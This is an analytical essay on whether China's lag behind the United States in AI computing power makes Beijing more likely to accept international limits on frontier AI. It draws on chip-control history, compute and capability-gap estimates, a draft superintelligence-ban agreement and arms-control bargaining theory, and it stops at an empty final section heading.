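# China's lag in computing power and its incentive to accept international limits on AI

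## The claim that a trailing China would favor AI limits

Nearly all of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States or China. US developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, partly because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Over the same period, researchers and campaigners have proposed international limits on the most powerful AI. Some want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such limit would last long without China's participation. People on opposite sides of the debate have argued that China's lag in computing power makes it more willing to accept limits.

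In its simplest form, the claim is that a state that expects to lose a race gains from a rule that stops the race. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a character who supports a pause argues that China has a stronger incentive to pause than America because China is losing. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also think China wants arms control on AI partly because it knows it is behind in models and hardware, but they take this as a reason for Washington to refuse.

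The claim assumes that a state weighs the value of a limit against its chance of winning the race. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, let *p* be the trailing state's chance of winning, and let *s* be what a stopped race is worth to it. The trailing state should then prefer the limit whenever *s* > *p*. If it gives itself one chance in five, it should accept any limit that it values at more than a fifth of a victory, and that threshold drops as it falls further behind. A leader with four chances in five should refuse any limit worth less to it than four-fifths of a victory. President Trump took roughly this position in September 2026 when he said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War tactic*.

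If the race might end in disaster for everyone, both sides have a separate reason to want a limit, whoever is ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, base their case on this reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments to act. If China accepted limits for this reason, its decision would not be evidence about the effect of trailing.

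The main counterclaim is that a trailing state sees a limit as a way to keep it behind. In the terms above, *s* is not constant. A gap that lowers China's chance of winning may also lower the value of stopping, because stopping today would leave China in second place. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, attributes this view to Beijing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, reporting that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese state media have said something similar about AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and the state-backed tabloid Global Times dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to Chen. But Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls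 on China. Because the editorial responded to a plan meant to keep China behind, it is weak evidence of how Beijing would receive a plan that bound both sides equally.

### Compute and the US chip controls

Compute is the computing power, chiefly from specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI systems. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain two measures of it that have confusingly similar names. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the calculations in a training run, the process that produces a model. FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. The paper cites an estimate that the compute behind the top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years.

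A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. For this reason Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, expects compute to be the decisive factor between the United States and China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in that conclusion. Progress also depends on algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, so a country short of chips can still advance, but later than its rival.

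Washington began to use this dependence in October 2022, when the Commerce Department required licenses to sell China equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. It intended to grant few of them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The main threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,840 (990 times 16), and the new rule also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below the threshold. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment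 and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity, and added 140 entities to its trade blacklist. Policy has since both tightened and loosened, and in December 2025 Trump signaled that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* recounts.

The controls limit AI, but only in China. Any joint limit that an American government proposed while the controls remained in force would come on top of them.

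### Four kinds of limit

A limit can help or hurt the trailing side, depending on its design, and the word "pause" is used for both kinds. Suppose the leader's largest possible training run uses 100 units of compute and the follower's uses 10.

A freeze would keep both sides at their current computing power, so the ratio would stay at ten to one for as long as the freeze lasted. This would protect the trailing country from falling further behind, say to twenty to one, but would also stop it from catching up. A government would therefore find a freeze appealing if it expected the gap to grow, and unappealing if it expected to close the gap. The mutual pause in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue is close to a freeze. Both countries would slow the training of new models but keep running their existing ones, and the United States has the better models.

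A common ceiling sets the same maximum level for both sides and lets the follower advance until it reaches that level. If the ceiling is 150 units, the leader reaches it first, the follower reaches it later, and the gap in the size of their training runs disappears. In theory, this design helps the trailing side more than any other. But a ceiling below what the follower has already achieved leaves it no room to advance. The benefit also depends on what the ceiling measures. A cap on the size of each training run does not stop a leader with ten times as many chips from carrying out ten runs at once or serving ten times as many users.

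In a lead-preserving slowdown, the leader slows down only as far as its lead allows. In the example, the follower might climb from 10 units to 60 or 80 while the leader waited near 100, but the leader would speed up again before the two drew level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes such a slowdown, in which companies in democratic countries would coordinate to limit the rate of progress in a way that he says would not sacrifice the US lead. If they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei considers this a serious national security risk. Amodei also expects stricter chip controls to widen the lead over three to five years, which would leave more room to slow down. In a follow-up essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for coordination with China on safety "while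 also holding the line on export controls".

Even that much catching up is uncertain. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. The United States could slow down without China's agreement, and doing so would give Beijing little reason to sign one.

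A ban prohibits both the leader and the follower from building a given kind of system. They can still compete on less capable systems, and the ten-to-one gap in computing power may persist or grow. But the lead matters less, because the leader can no longer use it to build the system that would have settled the contest. A follower that expected the leader to build superintelligence first gives up little under a ban and escapes the outcome it had most reason to fear, but one that expected to overtake the leader gives up its chance to get there first. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce superintelligence, so serious proposals for a ban also include a ceiling on training runs, set well below any plausible danger point.

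### The November 2025 draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is among the most detailed of these proposals. Its first article forbids every party to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines by what it could do: an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because such a test comes too late to be of use, the working rules concern training compute:

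- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits new training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, training is free.
- For further training of models that already exist, the cap is 10^23 FLOP.

The upper threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, four times the draft's limit.

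Chip tracking is meant to make these limits enforceable. Governments would locate existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would follow new chips from the factory. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site at first. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so a violator with one unmonitored cluster of that size would need two years at full theoretical speed to reach the training threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and about four years at a more realistic half speed. Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits, since the same 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model every year, so the draft also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence.

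Under the agreement, U.S. companies would have to stop the training runs in which they lead the world. The United States would also have the most chips to declare and the most investment at stake. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that verification might leak sensitive information. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

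China would have to stop as well. Its developers could not repeat training runs they have already completed, and the research limits would stop China from trying to make up for its shortage of chips with better algorithms. The government would have to declare every large cluster, presumably including chips smuggled in against US rules, and give inspectors access. In return, China would get formal equality with the United States despite its smaller share of the world's compute. The Executive Council that governs the agreement would at first have only these two countries as members. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. A sister text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the same training thresholds but gives China one vote among fifteen on a council that decides mostly by majority. That difference would matter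 a great deal to a government that suspects arms control serves the strong.

The draft aims at a ban and sets a common ceiling, but it would nearly freeze existing models, because both countries could keep running what they had on the day of signature and improve it only slightly. The better American models would stay better, but the United States would give up the power to extend its lead and to win anything decisive with it. By the argument about *s* and *p*, China should find this attractive if it is sure of losing, but not if it expects to catch up in a few years. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

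### Wanting, signing and complying

Arguments about China and AI limits often conflate three questions: whether Beijing would prefer a limit that both sides obeyed to an unrestricted race, whether it would sign an agreement imposing one, and whether it would comply after signing. The answers can differ in any combination, and trailing does not push all three in the same direction.

A government might want a limit but not sign one because it distrusts the other side, dislikes inspectors, or is holding out for concessions such as relief from chip controls. It might also sign a limit it does not want. Dodge and Hochberg expect this of Beijing, which they believe intends to cheat so that the rules slow the United States while China speeds up. A government with that plan wants only its rival limited, so its signature would not show whether it preferred to stop the race. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence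 for this intention is mostly analogy to German violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements, and China's own conduct under trade agreements.

McGuire, by contrast, thinks China's willingness to accept limits and comply with them depends on how far behind it is. At present he thinks Beijing is very unlikely to accept meaningful constraints, because it is only about eight months behind and believes it can catch up, and that it probably would not comply if it did accept them. If the gap were wide and growing, he expects that China would come to see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest, and that it would be more likely to comply for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating. The campaign group PauseAI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, takes compliance as given and argues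 that China should want a treaty too, provided that it binds other nations and has sufficient enforcement.

The three questions also need different evidence. Official speeches and editorials are at most evidence of what a government wants, and weak evidence even of that, because a government can praise international rules without committing to any. Drafts, votes and refusals in negotiations are evidence of what it would sign, but their relevance depends on what was being negotiated. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to McGuire's treating the present US–China dialogue as an arms control negotiation. If the dialogue's purpose is to reduce risks and not to agree on mutual limits, China's behavior there is weak evidence of whether it would sign a limit.

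Trailing may harm an agreement most by weakening compliance. Once the leader has actually stopped, a follower that cheats in secret may have a far better chance of winning than it had in the open race, because its rival is no longer advancing. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks the incentive to defect from a broad limit on the pace of AI could be enormous, and he would accept only agreements that have strong verification or are narrow enough that a violation would not give the violator an existential military advantage. A state that wants a limit because it is behind can therefore also have a reason to break it, unless the other side can detect the violation in time to respond.

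## How far behind China is in AI computing power

McGuire bases his argument on two figures for 2026, the eight-month lag and an estimate that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms. He gives no method for either figure.

The 2 percent figure compares annual chip production, while the eight-month figure is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Neither figure measures the compute each country has already installed, which a freeze would lock in, or how Chinese chips perform relative to American ones. China is behind on all four measures, but by very different amounts.

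### Installed compute

Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in October 2026. Epoch AI worked out these shares from customs records. They give the United States roughly seven times as much compute as China. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large AI chip clusters gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent, but the methods differ too much for the two counts to show a trend.

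Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips, wherever they are, by dividing chip companies' reported sales among buyers. Many of those divisions are uncertain, so it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median and a range that covers 90 percent of the results. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates from these data that China has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute, measured in electric power. China's share of actual computation is probably lower, because its chips do less work per watt.

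The ownership data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these made up roughly a third of all Chinese compute at the end of 2025, or 660,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a unit analysts use to add up different chips.) That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, but this total is uncertain because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

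A simple count of chips makes the gap look smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. But more than half of China's chips in that count were weakened versions that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. The paper argues that the gap should be measured by whether China can gather enough chips for at least one developer to match the leading US training runs, not by national totals. It judged that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American ones at the time, and could probably keep pace up to 300,000 or 500,000.

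Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of how far that concentration has gone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses company disclosures and satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Its current capacity is 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A single site doesn't show how much computing power Beijing could assemble by pooling chips from many companies. Still, the American clusters have grown to about ten times the size that CSIS used as its benchmark.

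### Chip output and performance per chip

Epoch AI has also compared Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia. These are its median estimates for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers, in quadrillions of operations per second | 2 | 13.5 |
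| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of the confidence intervals. The institute based this estimate on how many chips Huawei's memory supply could support, because high-bandwidth memory is now the bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in quantity, and the rest depend on smuggled memory and a stockpile of foreign memory that should run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

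This comparison is between two companies, while McGuire's is between two countries. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80 percent of the AI compute that China produces, so national output would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. For that to be 2 percent of the American total, US firms would have to produce 55 million, more than twice what Nvidia makes. Other US designers add a good deal, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in a single recent quarter. McGuire's figure still looks a little low, but it is the right order of magnitude. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a stronger claim, that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That does not fit these estimates, because a hundredfold increase on 880,000 would be nearly four times what Nvidia will ship this year.

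Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. With 8-bit numbers, Huawei's Ascend 950 runs at half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei is behind partly because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's speed advantage to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times next year, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts the lag at five to ten years.

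Nvidia's advantage is smaller when measured per dollar. At the rough prices in the table, its chips offer about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar as Huawei's, but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its newest system is meant to link up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Traffic between distant chips may be slow, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show whether it is.

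All these comparisons use specifications, and Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than they suggest because its software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

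### Capability lag

The best-documented estimate of the lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of problems) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists use to score exams. The method assigns each model an ability and each problem a difficulty. A model's chance of solving a problem rises with its ability minus the problem's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given problem. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28, so the American model's odds were about twelve times as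 good. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI gives no margin of error for this eight-month gap.

DeepSeek's results showed V4 matching US models that were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one public mathematics test, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and scores on an easy test bunch together near the top. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. Its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. McGuire's estimate of eight months matches CAISI's and may come from it.

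Epoch AI gets a similar answer from an index that combines many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a shorter estimate in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The estimate covers only cyber tasks and compares open models with closed ones, though the two open models it names, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like a US model released 4.3 months before it. DeepSeek V4 fell between models from August and November 2025, close to where CAISI put it. The gap was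 somewhat longer on tasks that require many steps.

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which AISI had not yet tested, and some people concluded that the lag had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Those votes reflect which answers people like rather than how well a model solves hard problems. In a preliminary evaluation of K3's cyber skills, CAISI still found Chinese models behind the American trend, but its figure for K3 comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error.

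Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). A small difference in scores can represent many months of work, so the percentage doesn't show how long China would take to close the gap.

Converting the gap into months also requires a choice of method, because new models appear at intervals and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next US model above or below it, which biases the answer in one direction or the other, or can fit smooth trend lines and measure the distance between them. CAISI fitted trend lines. It compared only publicly released models, so its estimate of eight months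 excludes any models that either side has not released.

### Why so large a compute gap produces so short a lag

Better algorithms are one reason China does not trail by years despite having a seventh of its rival's compute. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites an estimate that they halve the compute required for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country with one-seventh of the leader's compute would need log₂(7), or about 2.8, halvings to match the leader's current performance, which would take about 22 months. The measured lag is about a third of that, so better algorithms explain only part of why it is so short.

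Diffusion, the progress a follower makes by using the leader's knowledge, probably explains much of the rest. The leader pays for failed experiments, while the follower learns from published methods and from knowing that something worked. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, a model with about the same performance. A follower can also use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, at a fraction of the original cost. Egan reports that DeepSeek is widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how through distillation or informal conversations. Distillation may not transfer every skill equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason why K3 is worse at finding and exploiting software flaws than its other results would imply.

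National totals also exaggerate the difference between the largest American and Chinese training runs. American companies use much of their compute to recommend posts, place advertisements, answer searches and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same point about global compute and adds that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, the American advantage in total compute will lead more directly to an advantage in training.

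This is one of several reasons to expect the lag to grow. By the arithmetic above, every doubling of the compute ratio adds eight months to the time a follower needs to catch up through efficiency alone. Nvidia now makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, and would make about 100 times as much in 2028 if Huawei had no foreign memory. If the ratio of compute in use grew by the same factor, those two doublings would add 16 months. McGuire thinks tighter controls could widen the lag from eight months to 18 or 24, an increase of 10 to 16 months, which is plausible on these assumptions. The increase could be smaller, though, because the stock of chips in use changes more slowly than annual output and Chinese firms have sources of chips other than Huawei.

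AI companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. A company that lacks chips can distill a rival's model and still be unable to serve the result to hundreds of millions of people, so it earns less to spend on its next model. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. CSIS expects the Chinese approach of combining smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to fail in the long run, when a single leading model may need millions of chips.

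So far the lag has not grown. Egan wrote in July 2025 that it should widen as the controls took hold, but a year later AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks. The controls may just take longer to work, but Chinese planners have little reason yet to accept that the lag is widening.

### Whether Beijing expects to catch up

Chinese statements about the gap vary with the speaker's interests. Egan reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to McGuire, Chinese companies and government leaders have repeatedly called the US controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI. People who want the controls lifted have a reason to make this claim, but the chip figures support it. Huawei sells domestic alternatives to US chips, so it has an interest in playing down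 the gap. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported an executive's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US curbs and that Chinese models rivaled American ones.

Huawei's published plans are less optimistic than its executive's statements. The company relies on stacking layers of circuits to get around the limits of SMIC's machines, but it does not plan to use this method in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia should have stacked chips on sale in 2028. It is also unclear how far China can already train leading models on its own hardware. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

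The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set targets of catching up with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The latest five-year plan continues in that direction and prioritizes self-reliance in chips and computing power, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). These targets show what the government wants, but officials would probably have announced them whether or not they expected to meet them.

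Beijing's decisions about chips are better evidence of what it expects, because they involve a sacrifice. It has pressed companies to buy domestic chips and restricted imports of Nvidia's H200, even though Chinese developers are short of compute. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90 percent of China's market for high-end AI chips this year. If Beijing thought it was losing a race that would be decided in the next two years, it would be unlikely to turn away better chips. The policy makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest in which its own industry has time to improve. It could also reflect a fear of depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, which would justify the same sacrifice even if Beijing were pessimistic about the race.

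Beijing may not be trying to reach the frontier first. JPMorganChase describes a Chinese strategy of following closely with cheap, "good enough" models, spreading them quickly through the domestic economy and exporting Chinese systems to developing countries. The strategy depends on wide adoption and the use of AI in factories and machines mattering more than having the best model. China has strengths that suit this plan, including plentiful electricity, many engineers and a large manufacturing base. DeepSeek V4 also suits it, because in CAISI's tests it cost less to run than the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

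A country that follows this strategy can tolerate an eight-month lag, which may even save it money, since the leader pays for the exploration. It would be under much less pressure to stop the race than the compute figures suggest. But the strategy works only if a model eight months old is still good enough to compete with, and that would no longer be true if the leader built superintelligence and used the eight months to make its advantage permanent. It is harder to establish how much Beijing worries about this than how large the gap is. McGuire states as fact that China believes it can catch up. China's spending and chip policy are consistent with that, but one would also expect them from a government that does not think superintelligence is near.

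## Why a trailing state might want a limit, and why it might not

Even a seven-to-one gap in compute may not make China's leaders want a limit if they think they can catch up, or do not think superintelligence is near. A government deciding whether to accept a limit compares it with the result it expects from the race, so the present gap matters only to the extent that it affects that expectation.

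### How a bad forecast makes a limit attractive

The idea that enemies might cooperate over weapons was unfamiliar when American strategists developed it around 1960. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that the essential feature of arms control is "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things, but few expected to find common interests in the military competition itself. Schelling and Halperin did, because both sides can lose a war. They also denied that arms control was an alternative to military policy, so a government could sign a limit for the same selfish reasons that lead it to buy missiles.

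The same reasoning applies to a race, which costs both sides money and exposes both to danger. Some arrangement may therefore leave both better off than racing to the end. A state whose prospects get worse should then accept limits it used to reject.

This claim about China is sound but incomplete, because the leader makes the same calculation. Suppose again that winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The follower expects *p* from the race and the leader expects 1 − *p*, so their expectations add up to 1 whatever the size of the gap. A wider gap lowers the least the follower would accept to stop and raises the leader's minimum by the same amount. It affects who makes the concessions but doesn't create more room for a deal, whereas shared costs and dangers do. If the race has a probability *d* of ending in disaster for both sides, their expectations add up to only 1 − *d*, and more limits become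 acceptable to both as *d* rises.

Jervis notes that the early theorists treated the two rivals as interchangeable and left out how valuable each expected continued peace to be.

### Kydd's model of unequal rivals

Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models a race in which one side can afford more than the other. It formalizes the hawks' view that arms races are a form of bargaining. In the model, as Arlt describes it in *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018), two states dispute something they can divide. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. Each then spends part of its national income on arms, which improves its chances in a war but leaves it less to consume. The first state makes another offer, and finally each side decides whether to attack. A richer state can arm more heavily and so obtain a larger share.

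When both sides know each other's income, they can work out in advance how an arms race would end. As the bargaining argument predicts, the poorer state settles early to avoid the expense of losing the race, but it does so by conceding part of what is in dispute. Both states then spend only enough to deter an attack. For AI, this suggests the outcome is more likely to be a limit on the leader's terms, such as a freeze or a slowdown that preserves its lead, than a ban that treats both sides alike.

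If one state is unsure how much the other can afford to spend on arms, it may refuse the other's demand, and an arms race follows. A rich rival will outspend it and win a larger share of what is in dispute, while a poor one will arm only enough to keep what it has. Either way, the first state learns how much its rival can afford, and the two settle without a war. Kydd concludes that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed, in a dispute where the sides are uncertain of each other's strength.

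Income in the model represents a country's ability to sustain a race, which for AI would include its compute. Beijing might doubt that American companies can keep spending at their present rate, or that chips will remain decisive. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), and measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is winning. By Kydd's logic, such doubts can produce a race even when one side is far behind.

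In the model, the loser of an arms race can bargain again afterward. This fits AI badly, because a leader that came out of the race with superintelligence might have no reason to offer the follower anything. A government that foresaw this would have more reason to settle early than the model implies, since it might lose its chance to bargain if it raced to find out its true position.

### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

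McGuire's proposal is, in effect, to remove Beijing's doubts. He compares three paths that Washington could take:

- It could loosen the chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that China then complies with an agreement and does not turn its new capabilities against the United States.
- It could tighten the controls to widen the gap and gain leverage.
- It could keep its present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change Beijing's priorities.

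McGuire favors "maximum pressure" because he thinks the alternatives are gambles: loosening export controls relies on China's goodwill, and waiting relies on a disaster terrible enough to change its calculations. The pressure is meant to create a wide and growing gap between the two countries. He expects Beijing to change its mind if that happens and if it also sees the AI that America already has as a profound risk to its security. In his view, China would then have little leverage in the talks, and it would comply for fear that better American models would expose cheating and invite reprisal. Until then, he would allow a dialogue only on safety, with export controls off the agenda.

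On one view, an effective agreement is unattainable as long as China believes it has a chance of catching up and does not fear reprisal. Changing that belief would be hard, because a government that plans decades ahead might not be discouraged even if its lag grew from eight months to two years.

McGuire's argument about compliance is also incomplete. He says an agreement today would be impossible to verify, but he doesn't explain how a longer lead would expose a hidden data center. Better AI might help American analysts search satellite images or penetrate Chinese networks. Any protection the lead provided would also last only as long as the lead, so it is better suited to an agreement that keeps the United States ahead than to one that stops both countries.

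Agreements can also come about in ways that McGuire doesn't consider. As the Cold War ended, Jervis attributed progress in arms control more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to shifts in the balance of power. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a leadership transition or social unrest can make arms control possible. Washington can't control when political change happens in Beijing, so these accounts offer little basis for policy, but they suggest that the size of the computing gap is only one of several influences on whether China would accept limits.

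Some people who want a mutual pause defend the US export controls because they think China will agree to stop only if the alternative is a race it is losing. If Washington equalized compute first, they argue, Beijing would be well placed to race and would have no reason to sign. They say that countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. They add that the controls have already damaged relations, so lifting them would give up leverage without restoring trust. Critics answer that Washington already has plenty of leverage, that trust is scarcer, and that lifting the controls would restore some of it. They also point out that the Biden administration did not intend to negotiate a pause when it imposed the controls.

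Defenders of the chip controls are right that relief should come after China signs an agreement, since chips it already has can't be used to persuade it to sign. Washington could ease the controls in stages to reward compliance, and stop if China cheated. But China would still have reasons to agree even if it had as much computing power as the United States. It would still face a substantial chance of losing the race, along with any danger the race posed to everyone. It would ask for better terms, and an American government less sure of winning might be more willing to grant them.

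### Permanent inferiority

A trailing government has reason to suspect that a limit would keep it behind. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, along with disarmament and stability, as a major purpose of negotiation, and policymakers have often pursued several of these purposes in the same treaty. The suspicion matters more when the technology is valuable. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue that states resist limits on weapons of high military value even when the weapons could do enormous harm. Nuclear weapons, they note, cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but governments have found them uniquely useful and have kept them, while most have renounced chemical weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they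 consider critical to their political goals.

The best reply to this objection is that the trailing state might not reach equality even without a freeze. If the gap would otherwise keep growing, or the leader could turn its lead into lasting dominance, the trailing state would be better off with a secure second place. A freeze could also be temporary. If it covered training runs but not chip factories, China could build up its chip industry in the meantime and be in a stronger position when the agreement expired. That would make a temporary freeze more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

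### The leader's reasons to agree

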